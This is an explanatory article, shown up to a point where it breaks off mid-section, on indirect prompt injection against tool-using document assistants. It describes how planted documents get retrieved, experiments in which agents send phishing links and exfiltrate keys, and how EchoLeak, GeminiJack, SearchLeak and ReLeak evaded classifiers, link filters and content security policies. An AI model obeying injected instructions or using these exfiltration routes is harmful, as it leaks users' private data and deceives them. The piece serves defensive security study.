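# What injected instructions can do to document assistants with tools: data theft, persistence, false answers and denial of service

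## What is a document assistant with tools, and what is an injected instruction?

A document assistant is a program that answers questions using an organisation's own files, such as manuals, support tickets, wiki pages, contracts and email. It uses a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The program finds files relevant to the question, gives them to the model and shows the user what the model writes. Many of these assistants also have tools, which let the model's output make the surrounding software do things like send an email or open a web page.

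Anyone who can add text to the files can try to give the assistant instructions, which is called prompt injection. This can work because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the contents of the files as one stretch of text, and it has no reliable way to distinguish the operator's instructions from a sentence that a stranger wrote in a file. The effect depends largely on what the assistant can read and what its tools can do.

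### Finding the passages

A language model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That knowledge is hard to update, users cannot trace it to a source, and it rarely includes a company's private files. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave a model an external memory to search and found that it wrote more specific and more factual text than a strong model using only its parameters. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, has since become the general name for fetching relevant passages from a document store and giving them to a language model to answer a question.

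Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, divide the work into two phases. In the first, which happens in advance, software splits every document into short passages, or chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together, so a passage on resetting passwords lands near a question about a forgotten login even if the two share few words. A database stores the vectors. Chunk size is a compromise. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that long chunks bury the main point and short ones break up the meaning.

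The second phase runs each time somebody asks something. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the database looks for the stored vectors nearest to it. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, one at (1, 0) scores 0.80 and one at (0, 1) scores 0.60. If the system keeps the top two, the model never reads the third. Engineers call this step top-K retrieval, where K is the number of passages the system keeps. Many systems add a reranker, another model that compares the question with each of those passages more closely and reorders them.

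In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) write the answer as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where F is the language model, q the question, R(q, D) the passages the retriever picked from the document store D, and P the operator's instructions. The formula has three separate inputs, but in a running system the software joins them into a single sequence of text called the context, which is everything the model reads before it responds.

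In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks by what percentage revenue rose from 2023 to 2024. A top-3 retriever returns one passage giving revenue of $8 million for 2023, one giving $10 million for 2024, and one placing the company's headquarters in Zurich. The model correctly answers 25%. The Zurich passage is useless here and was included only because the retriever had to return three passages. This basic form of RAG ranks passages only by closeness of meaning, and no step checks who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

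### Letting the model act

A language model produces only text, so developers need a convention for turning text into actions, usually function calling. The developer gives the model a list of functions, with the name, purpose and expected arguments of each. Instead of answering, the model can then output a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments. For example, a tool call to send an email would include the recipient's address and the body of the message.

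OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange between an application and a model in five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools it can call. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the matching code, sends the output back to the model, and receives either a final answer or another call. Software that repeats this loop to complete a task is an agent.

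The model outputs a request for a tool call, and other software executes it. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. In both cases the executing software holds the credentials, so the model needs no password, and each call has whatever permissions those credentials carry. The credentials may belong to the employee who asked the question, or to a service account with broader access than any single employee has. A mail server, for example, receives a valid request from an authorised program, and nothing in the request records which sentence in the context led to it. Security engineers have long called this weakness the confused deputy, in which someone without permission gets a more privileged party to do the job for them.

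### An example: the company help desk

In an invented example, a company's IT help desk runs an assistant with five tools. The assistant can search the company's documents, open web addresses, send email, create wiki pages, and save notes to a persistent memory, which it reads in later conversations. The document store holds manuals, the internal wiki, past tickets and email sent to the support address.

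An employee, Maria, writes that her new laptop will not connect to the company network from home. She asks for the fix, and asks the assistant to email it to her colleague Tom, who has the same fault. The request goes through like this:

1. The model outputs a search call with a short query about failed connections on new laptops.
2. The software embeds the query and returns the top three passages: a wiki page on security certificates, a month-old ticket in which a technician solved the same problem, and a page on ordering laptops, which is no help.
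3. The model now has the operator's instructions, Maria's message and the three passages in its context. It outputs an email call, with Tom's address and the steps from the old ticket.
4. The software sends the message from the help desk's mailbox and returns a confirmation.
5. The model writes Maria an answer with the same steps and tells her that Tom has them too.

In the ticket, the technician had written something like "install the new certificate, then restart". This is an instruction in a retrieved document, and the assistant was right to use it. A help desk's files consist largely of instructions, so the assistant has to judge correctly which ones to pass on to a person and which, if any, to carry out itself.

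### Direct and indirect injection

The software developer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls that he based it on SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Both attacks happen because trusted and untrusted text are mixed. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) likewise attributes prompt injection to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel.

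In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in material that the model will read while somebody else is using the assistant. An employee who tricks the help-desk assistant directly may get no further than their own access allows, if the company has set up the credentials carefully. An outsider who does it indirectly gains the access of whoever is asking. NIST points out that the person harmed is often the system's own user.

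A planted document is any email, page, ticket or file into which an attacker has put text meant to steer the assistant. At the help desk, it might be a customer's ticket about a broken printer, with a few lines below the complaint telling the assistant to look something up and email it to an outside address. The ticket has no effect until, weeks later, an employee asks about printers, the ticket ranks among the top three passages, and those lines enter the context beside the wiki page. According to Mu and colleagues, the attacker must both get the text retrieved and have it change what the model then writes. Success is never certain, because the same model can respond differently to the same text on two occasions.

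The first systematic account of all this came from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. They listed six threats:

- information gathering, such as stealing personal data or chat sessions
- fraud
- intrusion into the systems that the model connects to
- malware, including injected text that copies itself from one assistant to another
- manipulated content, such as false summaries and hidden sources
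- loss of availability

To show that these attacks were practical, they built a mock assistant with tools much like the help desk's: web search, page viewing, URL fetching, email, an address book and a simple memory. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time, by hiding text in web pages on their own machine. In one session, the chatbot used several turns of small talk to get the tester's name, then offered a link containing it, although the hidden text had specified only the goal, not the method.

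The models tested in the paper are long out of date, and its results are demonstrations. The mock assistant ran on prepared content, and Greshake and colleagues did not measure an attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the stated goal). They judged that too complicated for live conversations and left it to others. They did report that their injections often worked on the first draft, even with spelling mistakes, and that attacks on a code-completion tool were much less effective inside larger programs. The paper's list of harms is still in use, and NIST draws many of its examples of indirect injection from this one paper.

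### Who can write to the store, and what they know

At most companies, a great many people can write text that the assistant will read. Anyone in the world can send mail to a support address. Customers file tickets, which the help desk keeps because old tickets are useful. Web authors have no access to the company's document store, but the assistant reads their text whenever it opens their page, including text that the page hides from human readers. Colleagues can edit the wiki, and even a well-meaning colleague's account can be a source of planted instructions, because an attacker may have taken it over or the colleague may have uploaded a supplier's PDF without reading all of it. Greshake and colleagues described a similar case, in which a user copies text containing planted instructions from an attacker's website and pastes it into the chat.

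The attacker's assumed knowledge varies more from study to study. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's parameters; black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing about it; and gray-box for anything in between. Published success rates depend heavily on this assumption. Tran and colleagues warn that many attacks on RAG systems still assume white-box access to the retriever or the language model, so it is uncertain how well they would work against a system that the attacker can only probe from outside.

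The attacker targeting the help desk can add one document to the store and guess roughly what employees ask about, but cannot see the operator's instructions, the other documents or the assistant's answers, and cannot alter the model. These limits matter less if the company bought its assistant off the shelf, because the attacker can probably buy the same product and practise on it.

### What the victim loses

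Security engineers usually sort harms by which of three properties an attack compromises. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the data, integrity means data and actions are what they should be, and availability means the service works when people need it. NIST sorts indirect injection the same way, but uses "privacy" in place of "confidentiality".

| Property lost | Harm | At the help desk |
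|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Leaked data | The assistant copies a line from a private ticket into an email to an outsider |
| Integrity | Unintended actions | The assistant creates a wiki page that nobody asked for |
| Integrity | Wrong answers | The assistant gives employees a false number for the bank's fraud line |
| Availability | Refusals | The assistant declines every question about network access |
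| Availability | Wasted computation | The assistant runs a long, pointless series of searches before each answer |

These categories overlap slightly. NIST describes attacks that combine integrity and privacy attacks, in which the model first gets a user to reveal information and then sends it elsewhere.

The table leaves out two items on Greshake and colleagues' list. They classed persistence, where an injected instruction outlasts the conversation, as intrusion, and self-copying text as malware. It makes more sense to treat both as ways any harm in the table can last or spread. A poisoned note in the assistant's memory can make it leak data every Monday, give everyone the same wrong phone number, or block one topic for months. A wiki page the assistant wrote under an attacker's influence can carry any of these harms to the next employee who searches for it.

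### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can make an assistant leak private data if the assistant combines three things that Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The help desk's assistant has all three. Document search gives it access to private data, while tickets, incoming mail and web pages expose it to untrusted content. It can send data out by email or by opening a web address, since the address can contain data that the site's owner receives with the request. Engineers call any such route an exfiltration channel.

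A single tool can supply two or all three of the parts. Willison cites a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read private code, read public issues (which anyone can file), and publish changes where outsiders could see them. Willison (2026) applies the test to Anthropic's Claude chat, where memories of past conversations are the private data and one web-fetching tool supplies the other two parts. Anthropic had restricted the addresses that the tool could open, but a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a hole in the restriction. This kind of theft fails if any one part is completely removed, so vendors have usually repaired such flaws, including EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, by blocking the route by which data leaves.

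The test covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. Without email and web access, the help desk's assistant passes the test, but a planted ticket can still make it write wiki pages and save memories. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third part of the test to cover such actions. Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. An assistant that can create a wiki page has the third property, because creating a page changes state.

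Even the wider rule does not cover wrong answers. Meta acknowledges this and classes misinformation in a response among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. That seems right for a question about printers but doubtful for one about where to send a payment. A false answer also requires far less access than a theft, since an assistant with no tools and no secrets can give one just from being exposed to untrusted content.

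## How does a planted document reach the model, and why does the model obey it?

The retriever must return a planted document and the model must then act on it, so the attack success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(model acts, given retrieval)

Many published tests measure only how often the model acts on malicious text, because the researchers put the text into the context themselves. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) describe tests in which the user asks about the "latest email", which happens to be the attacker's, or the document store contains only the malicious text. Their own tests used ordinary questions and large document stores, and measured both how often the malicious text was retrieved and how often the model acted on it.

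### Getting into the top five

Chang and colleagues divide planted text into two parts. The attack fragment contains the instructions. The trigger fragment goes in front of it, and its only job is to make the retriever pick the text. If q is the question, E the embedding model, x the trigger fragment and a the attack fragment, the planted text scores

s(x) = cos(E(q), E(x + a))

where x + a is simply one string followed by the other. A retriever that returns K passages will return the planted one if s(x) is higher than the score of the K-th best genuine passage. The attacker doesn't have to beat the best passage in the store, only the weakest one that would otherwise have made the cut.

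Suppose an employee asks the help desk why a new laptop won't connect from home, and the system retrieves the five passages that best match the question. In this invented example, the best genuine passages score 0.83, 0.79, 0.76, 0.73 and 0.71. An attacker's text telling the assistant to email a file to an outside address scores 0.42 because it is about email, not laptops, so the model never reads it. If the attacker adds an opening that matches the question, the text scores 0.78, ranks third and displaces the passage that scored 0.71. Blocker documents, which make an assistant decline a question, must also score high enough to be retrieved.

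A short opening can move the score this far because a passage has only one vector, which embedding models often compute by pooling the contributions of all its tokens (words and pieces of words). On-topic words pull that vector towards the question's vector even if the rest of the passage is about something else.

The attacker can't see the store, so they don't know that the trigger must score above 0.71. The search therefore looks for the trigger of a given length that maximises s(x). It requires only the ability to submit text to the embedding model and get vectors back, which several companies sell as a service, so the attacker doesn't need the model's parameters. Chang and colleagues adapted the existing cross-entropy method, which samples many candidates and shifts later samples towards those that scored best. This finds high-scoring triggers but doesn't guarantee that any will score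 above 0.71.

### How often it works

Chang and colleagues ran their tests on 11 collections from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems. The collections cover subjects such as finance, medicine and fact checking, and the largest has 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they used 100 questions, added one planted document per question, and checked whether it reached the top five search results. The attack fragment in each planted document was an instruction to give a fixed answer whatever the question.

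Without a trigger, the retriever never returned the planted document in any collection. With a ten-token trigger, it returned the document for 94% of questions on average. The "near-100%" in the paper's summary is right for eight of the collections. The lowest figures were 74% for MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, and 78% for ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments. With a five-token trigger, the average was 63%.

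The size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents already matched the question. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity of 0.75 where the attack succeeded, and as much as 0.82 where it failed. At the help desk, a question that five passages in the manuals already answer should be harder to hijack than one that nobody has documented.

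All of those results come from one embedding model. The paper compares eight models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, only on the finance collection, where it reports near-perfect retrieval. Preparing a trigger cost about $0.21 per target question with the OpenAI or Voyage model and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's. However, the attacker has to know or guess which embedding model the victim uses. Triggers made with a small Qwen model worked on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, while those made with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

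The finding that text without a trigger never gets retrieved also comes from a test of text unrelated to the questions. In another experiment, the planted documents were false statements about the subject of the question, and without a trigger they reached the top five results for 46%, 56% and 100% of questions in three collections. A help-desk ticket is more like these documents. If an attacker writes a believable complaint about a printer and puts instructions underneath, the complaint gets the instructions retrieved, as a trigger would, provided that the software doesn't store the two parts as separate chunks.

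### The email experiment

To measure both probabilities together, Chang and colleagues built assistants that searched one person's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from the collapsed US energy company. The assistants used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, both older OpenAI models, and could search and send email, list contacts and run Python code. In a multi-agent version, an orchestrator gave tasks to separate agents for searching the mail, writing code and running it. Another model wrote ten questions about the mailbox, such as how staff confirm deals with brokers. The researchers planted one email per question and ran each experiment five times.

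The table gives results for the paper's strongest variant, in which each planted email began with a trigger followed by the question itself. A phishing link leads to a fake page that tricks people into giving something away.

| What the planted email asked for | GPT-4o did it | GPT-4o mini did it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Yes" to the question | 16% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 84% | 74% |
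| Copy the planted instructions into that email | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run code that sends out a secret key (one agent) | 2% | 22% |
| Run code that sends out a secret key (several agents) | 80% | 36% |

The retriever returned the planted email in at least 98% of cases for every row, so the differences between rows come almost entirely from what the model did after retrieval. The 80% is the paper's best-known result, and its abstract rounds it up to "over 80%". The key in the test was a dummy SSH key, a file that normally lets its owner log in to other computers, and the code sent it to an address on the same machine.

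GPT-4o was much less safe in the multi-agent version. Chang and colleagues suggest this was because the agent that ran the code received it from another agent and never saw the email it came from. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and they also adapted the planted instructions for the multi-agent version.

In the phishing-link task, success depended on how often the retriever returned the planted email and how often the model acted on it. When the email began with only a copy of the question, GPT-4o's retriever returned it 56% of the time and the attack succeeded 38% of the time, so the model acted on about 68% of the planted emails it read. A trigger alone raised retrieval to 100% and success to 66%, so nearly all the improvement came from retrieval. With GPT-4o mini, success rose less, from 51% to 64%, because the model acted on a smaller share of what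 it read.

In the paper's other email tasks, copying the question was enough to reach the top five every time, even though the assistants often rewrote the question before searching. In one log, a thirteen-word question about deal discrepancies became a two-word search. Against a single mailbox, an attacker who can guess the question may not need an optimised trigger.

Attacks succeeded more often in plain question answering, where the model had no tools. Chang and colleagues tried the fixed-answer attack on eleven open models across the BEIR collections, and the success rate was often close to 100%. Larger models were no safer. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable than versions without that training, which makes sense because the attack relies on the model following instructions.

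### Defences the paper tried

Chang and colleagues also tested three defences that work at the retrieval stage:

- **Rewording the question before searching.** Retrieval of the planted document fell by less than 10% in most collections, although in one on COVID-19 research it fell to about 44%. When the attacker prepared the trigger against several wordings at once, it recovered.
- **Filtering out unnatural text.** Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a string of loosely connected keywords scores high. On the finance collection, genuine documents averaged 46.6 and planted ones 154.1, which looks like an easy way to tell them apart. But repeating the planted text within the document cut its perplexity to 14.4, because repetition is easy to predict. A filter that also looked for repetition might do better, but the paper does not test one.
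- **Blanking out words.** Removing ten tokens at random left retrieval at 100%. Removing exactly the trigger's tokens worked much better, but a defender doesn't know which ones they are, and many are ordinary words such as "business".

These results cover only systems that search by comparing embeddings. Chang and colleagues did not test keyword search or re-ranking, and they say that either could weaken the attack.

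### Keyword search, re-ranking and access rules

Many real systems use hybrid search, which combines similarity of meaning, measured with embeddings, and an older score that counts shared words. This can stop an attacker who has prepared only for embeddings. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, planted pairs of documents among 67,941 posts from a security forum. An attack needed both documents to reach the top five search results. This happened in 19 of 50 attacks with embeddings alone and in none with hybrid search.

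Then Thornton prepared documents for both kinds of score at once, and all 25 attacks reached the results, this time in a sample of 2,000 posts. The success rate fell to between 20% and 44% if the documents also had to stay out of the results for unrelated questions, which makes an attack harder to notice, but not every attacker will care about that. These are small tests by a single author, and they did not use Chang and colleagues' search.

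An attacker who knows the question can get past keyword search even more simply, by repeating the question in the planted document. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one document containing the full question reached the top ten results of a hybrid search for 100% of questions about scientific claims and 89% of questions about nutrition and medicine. A filter that rejected documents containing nearly all of a question's words kept these out, but on the medical collection it also halved a standard measure of how well the system ranked genuine results.

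Sung and colleagues also measured how much of the question an attacker has to guess. For 162 long questions, they built planted documents around a few words picked at random from each question. With five planted documents per question, two words were enough to reach the top ten 39.5% of the time, and four words 89.5%. So an attacker who knows the subject and some of the vocabulary doesn't need the exact wording. An outsider can easily guess that employees will ask about laptops and passwords, but can't easily guess the internal name of an unannounced project they will ask about.

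Re-rankers are a different sort of obstacle because they read the question and a passage together, so they can mark down a passage in which somebody has pasted a question into unrelated text. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that existing attacks do well against basic RAG but lose much of their success when a re-ranker is added. It also proposes appending the question to every candidate passage before re-ranking, so that the attacker's copy no longer gives an advantage.

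Re-ranking and hybrid search give only partial protection. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), re-ranking reduced the share of attacks that reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%. Adding hybrid search reduced it to 67.3%, but the attack still succeeded 41.5% of the time. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes planted documents designed to survive both chunking and re-ranking, in which each passage makes sense by itself and seems to answer the question.

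Chang, Sung and Thornton did not test access rules, which limit search results to documents that the person asking is allowed to open. With such rules, a document planted in one team's folder should reach fewer people. The rules would do little against instructions planted in a support ticket, because the whole help desk is supposed to be able to read it.

### One sequence of text

Once the planted document is in the context, the model has to tell it apart from a genuine request. To help, chat software inserts role tags that label each stretch of text as system instructions, a user's message, the model's own reasoning, its answer, or tool output. Developers train models to give the most weight to system instructions, then to the user, and to treat tool output as information, not orders.

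A tag, however, is more tokens in the same sequence. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, point out that the same layers of the model process trusted and untrusted text, with no hard boundary between them. The tag can influence how the model handles the words that follow, but so can the style of those words. In ordinary conversations, text tagged as a user's message also reads like one, so training on them does little to make a model rely on the tag over the style.

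Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested which of the two prevails when they conflict. They used probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally for each token. To train a probe, they put identical copies of ordinary web text inside each of five kinds of role tag and trained the probe to identify the tag. Because the text was always the same, the probe could learn only from the tag's effect on those numbers.

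They then ran the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with no tags and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags. Text that reads like reasoning therefore gets about the same probe score with or without the reasoning tag.

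A planted document exploits the same weakness when it contains text that reads like a user's request but arrives as tool output. Ye and colleagues took users' messages from 200 real conversations and put them inside tool tags. If the models identified the source of text by its tag, the probes should have given these messages close to a 0% probability of being user text. On four open models, that probability was between 76% and 88%, and the probability of being tool output never exceeded 20%.

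### Does role confusion explain obedience?

Ye and colleagues hid a command in web pages that an agent had been asked to summarise. The command told the agent to upload a file of credentials. Its wording never changed, but the text around it came from 212 templates. They grouped 1,000 attempts by the probability the probe gave that the command was user text. The agent complied 2% of the time in the group with the lowest probability and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

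That is a correlation, and a template could raise both numbers for some other reason. A separate experiment, on harmful chat requests, comes closer to testing cause. When researchers rephrased attack text so that it no longer resembled a trusted role but kept its argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The evidence is limited because the web-page experiment used one command and one model, gpt-oss-20b, and all four models that the researchers probed are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Models also usually don't obey. In another test by Ye and colleagues, most models followed a plain injected command in 0–2% of attempts, though gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. They attribute this resistance to models having learned to recognise familiar attacks. If they are right, unfamiliar attacks would remain a problem. Developers also train models specifically to resist injected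 instructions.

Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security vendor Operant AI, tested an adapted version of the probe on two other open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They measured how often the probe scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so guessing would get 50%. The probe got 82% on Qwen and 80% on Gemma for attacks that succeeded, and 63% and 76% for attacks that failed. This fits the theory that confusion about roles is associated with obedience. But measuring how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task worked better on successful attacks, at 95% and 89%.

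Gupta and Tembey also cite a result from Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which a small Qwen model had met an injection and a probe had detected this inside the model. In 47% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its output and still failed to take a defensive action. Role confusion, in which the model mistakes injected text for the user's, is unlikely to fully explain these failures, because the model had evidently identified the text as suspicious.

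Whether the model obeys also depends on what the instruction asks for. In the email experiment, GPT-4o followed a command to answer "Yes" 16% of the time and a command to send a phishing link to every contact 98% of the time, although the text framing the two commands was nearly identical. Chang and colleagues observe that GPT-4o was cautious about openly harmful strings but willing to carry out routine email work. The phishing instruction presented the mass email as a survey that would help answer the user's question, so the model may have treated it as part of the user's task.

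## How does private data leave through links, images and files?

Once a model has acted on a planted document, the stolen data still has to reach the attacker, and many assistants can't send email. In early 2025, researchers found a way to steal data without a click through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so they had it write the data into a web address.

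A web address gives the name of a server and then the path to a page, often followed by a question mark and parameters, such as "colour=red" on a shop's website. The browser sends the path and parameters to the server, which normally logs every request. If the path contains a customer's bank details and the page doesn't exist, the server returns an error message, but the bank details stay in the log.

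At the help desk, an attacker could plant a ticket that instructs the assistant to search old tickets for passwords and end its answer with an address on the attacker's site that includes a password as a parameter. The password leaves the company only when software requests that address, and that software is usually the employee's browser, not one of the assistant's tools. So removing the assistant's email and web tools doesn't stop this leak if its answers can still contain links or images.

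The technique is older than the attacks on Copilot. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues used it to get Bing Chat to produce a link containing the tester's name. Willison (2025) reports that such attacks had turned up in a dozen products by June 2025.

### Who requests the address?

If the model writes a link, the employee has to click it before any data leaves. A careful employee may not, especially if the link has nothing to do with the question.

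An image can leak data without the employee clicking anything. Assistants usually format their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation for formatting, such as asterisks around a word to make it bold. An image in Markdown is just a short description and a web address. When the chat window displays the answer, the browser automatically requests the picture from the server at that address, as it does for pictures on any web page. The attacker's server can return a transparent dot or nothing, so the employee sees at most a broken-image icon.

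A website can limit this by sending the browser a content security policy, an allowlist of the domains (roughly, the websites) from which a page may load images, scripts and other material. If the model writes an image address on any other domain, the browser doesn't send the request and the attacker gets nothing. Restricting image sources doesn't affect ordinary links, so it doesn't protect an employee who clicks one.

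The policy also covers only requests that the browser makes. Many large websites have features that fetch an outside address given as a parameter. For example, a chat service fetches a page to show a preview, and a search engine fetches a picture to find similar ones. An attacker can therefore have the model write an image address on a permitted domain, with the attacker's own address, containing the private data, as a parameter. The browser sends the request because the domain is on its list. The permitted site's server, not the browser, then fetches the attacker's address, so the policy doesn't block it. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

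| Route | What makes the request | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Link | The browser, after a click | Removing outside links from answers; a wary user |
| Image | The browser, when it displays the answer | A content security policy |
| Fetch by a trusted server | The server, when it receives an address as a parameter | Restricting what that server fetches, or taking its domain off the list |

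A policy that permits a whole domain permits every feature on it, including any that the company adds later. Permitting only particular paths is safer, provided that none of them leads to a feature that fetches outside addresses.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, later reconstructed the attack from Aim's disclosure. The planted document was an email to an employee, and Copilot retrieved it when the employee later asked a question. Microsoft had three defences in place, and Aim found a gap in each:

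1. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions. Aim phrased its email as an ordinary request to the person receiving it, and the classifier missed it.
2. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the commonest way of writing a link in Markdown but not the reference style, which puts the address on a separate line. With this gap alone, the attacker could get the data if the employee clicked.
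3. A content security policy stopped the browser from loading images from unknown domains. Aim had Copilot write an image instead of a link, and gave it an address on a Microsoft Teams domain that the policy permitted. A preview feature on that domain fetched the attacker's address.

The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image and nothing connecting it to a message from outside the company.

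EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale. Microsoft began fixing the flaw by April 2025 and finished in May. It made the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft acknowledged the flaw and had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

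Some of Microsoft's changes covered more than this one attack. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from outside email. They also mention reports of a setting that keeps outside email away from Copilot in some situations, though its answers are then less complete.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused data theft in a production system. That claim is hard to reconcile with the dozen products Willison describes, in which the same kind of theft had already worked. Fortune (2025) makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. This is easier to defend, because the earlier cases Willison describes relied on the user clicking a link.

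Aim's test showed that the whole sequence could work. A single success is reason enough for a vendor to fix a flaw, but it gives little information about how often the attack succeeds.

### Other ways in, the same way out

Noma Security, which sells AI security software, disclosed GeminiJack in December 2025. It affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's documents, mail and calendars. By Noma's account, the attacker shared a Google document with someone at the target company, and the document contained instructions for the assistant. When an employee later ran an ordinary search that brought up the document, the assistant looked for sensitive material in the company's other data and put what it found into an image address, which the browser requested. Google responded by changing how Gemini Enterprise retrieves documents and separating it from Vertex AI Search,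 a related product that had used the same underlying system.

GeminiJack used the simplest version of the image route, so it differs from EchoLeak mainly in delivering its instructions through a shared document instead of an email. The text of a shared document doesn't pass through the company's email filters, and a rule that keeps outside email away from the assistant would not have stopped the attack either.

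*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that needs no planted document. Researchers at the data-security company Varonis attacked Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. The search page takes its search term from the URL, so a link can open the page with a search already running. Copilot treated this text as instructions as well as a search query. An attacker could therefore write instructions into a link and send it to an employee, and one click would start the theft.

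The attacker therefore needs the user to click a link, but doesn't need to get anything into the search results. The instructions reach the model as the user's own request, so even a model that tracked role tags perfectly would have reason to follow them, and a classifier that checks only retrieved documents would not examine them. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the link pointed to a genuine Microsoft domain, so phishing detectors were unlikely to flag it.

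The attack again used an image to send the data out. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web-page code in Copilot's answer into harmless plain text, but it took effect only after Copilot had finished writing. The page displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so the browser had already requested the image. The content security policy permitted all of Bing's domains, so the request could go through Bing's search-by-image feature, which fetched the attacker's address. In Taler's demonstration, the stolen data was the title of an email, where services often put login codes.

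The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned SearchLeak the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical on its own scale. Microsoft's CVSS score for the flaw was only 6.5, or medium. Varonis published the details on 15 June. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* notes that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers and that there were no reports of exploitation.

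Taler concludes that software should clean up an answer before the browser displays any of it, and that companies should treat every permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible exfiltration channel. The second recommendation matters more for other products because it applies however the injected instructions reached the assistant.

### ReLeak's three routes

Bing was soon part of another attack. On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs, formerly the Aim Security team that found EchoLeak, disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Simonovich (2026) presented them as a sequel. In each one, an unread email carries the instructions and Copilot retrieves it while answering an ordinary work question, but the data gets out in a different way.

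Copilot writes confidential data into an image address, the browser loads the image through Bing, and Microsoft's servers pass the data on to the attacker. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, compares this to how data left in SearchLeak, except that the user doesn't have to click. SearchLeak was public in June, and Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, so whatever Microsoft changed after SearchLeak still left a usable path through Bing.

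**A link inside a saved file.** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and the planted email made it save one containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's background software, which processes new files in its storage services OneDrive and SharePoint, then requested the link. In Cato's tests, according to Antipov, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file. Closing the chat would not have stopped this, and a content security policy can't prevent it because no browser takes part.

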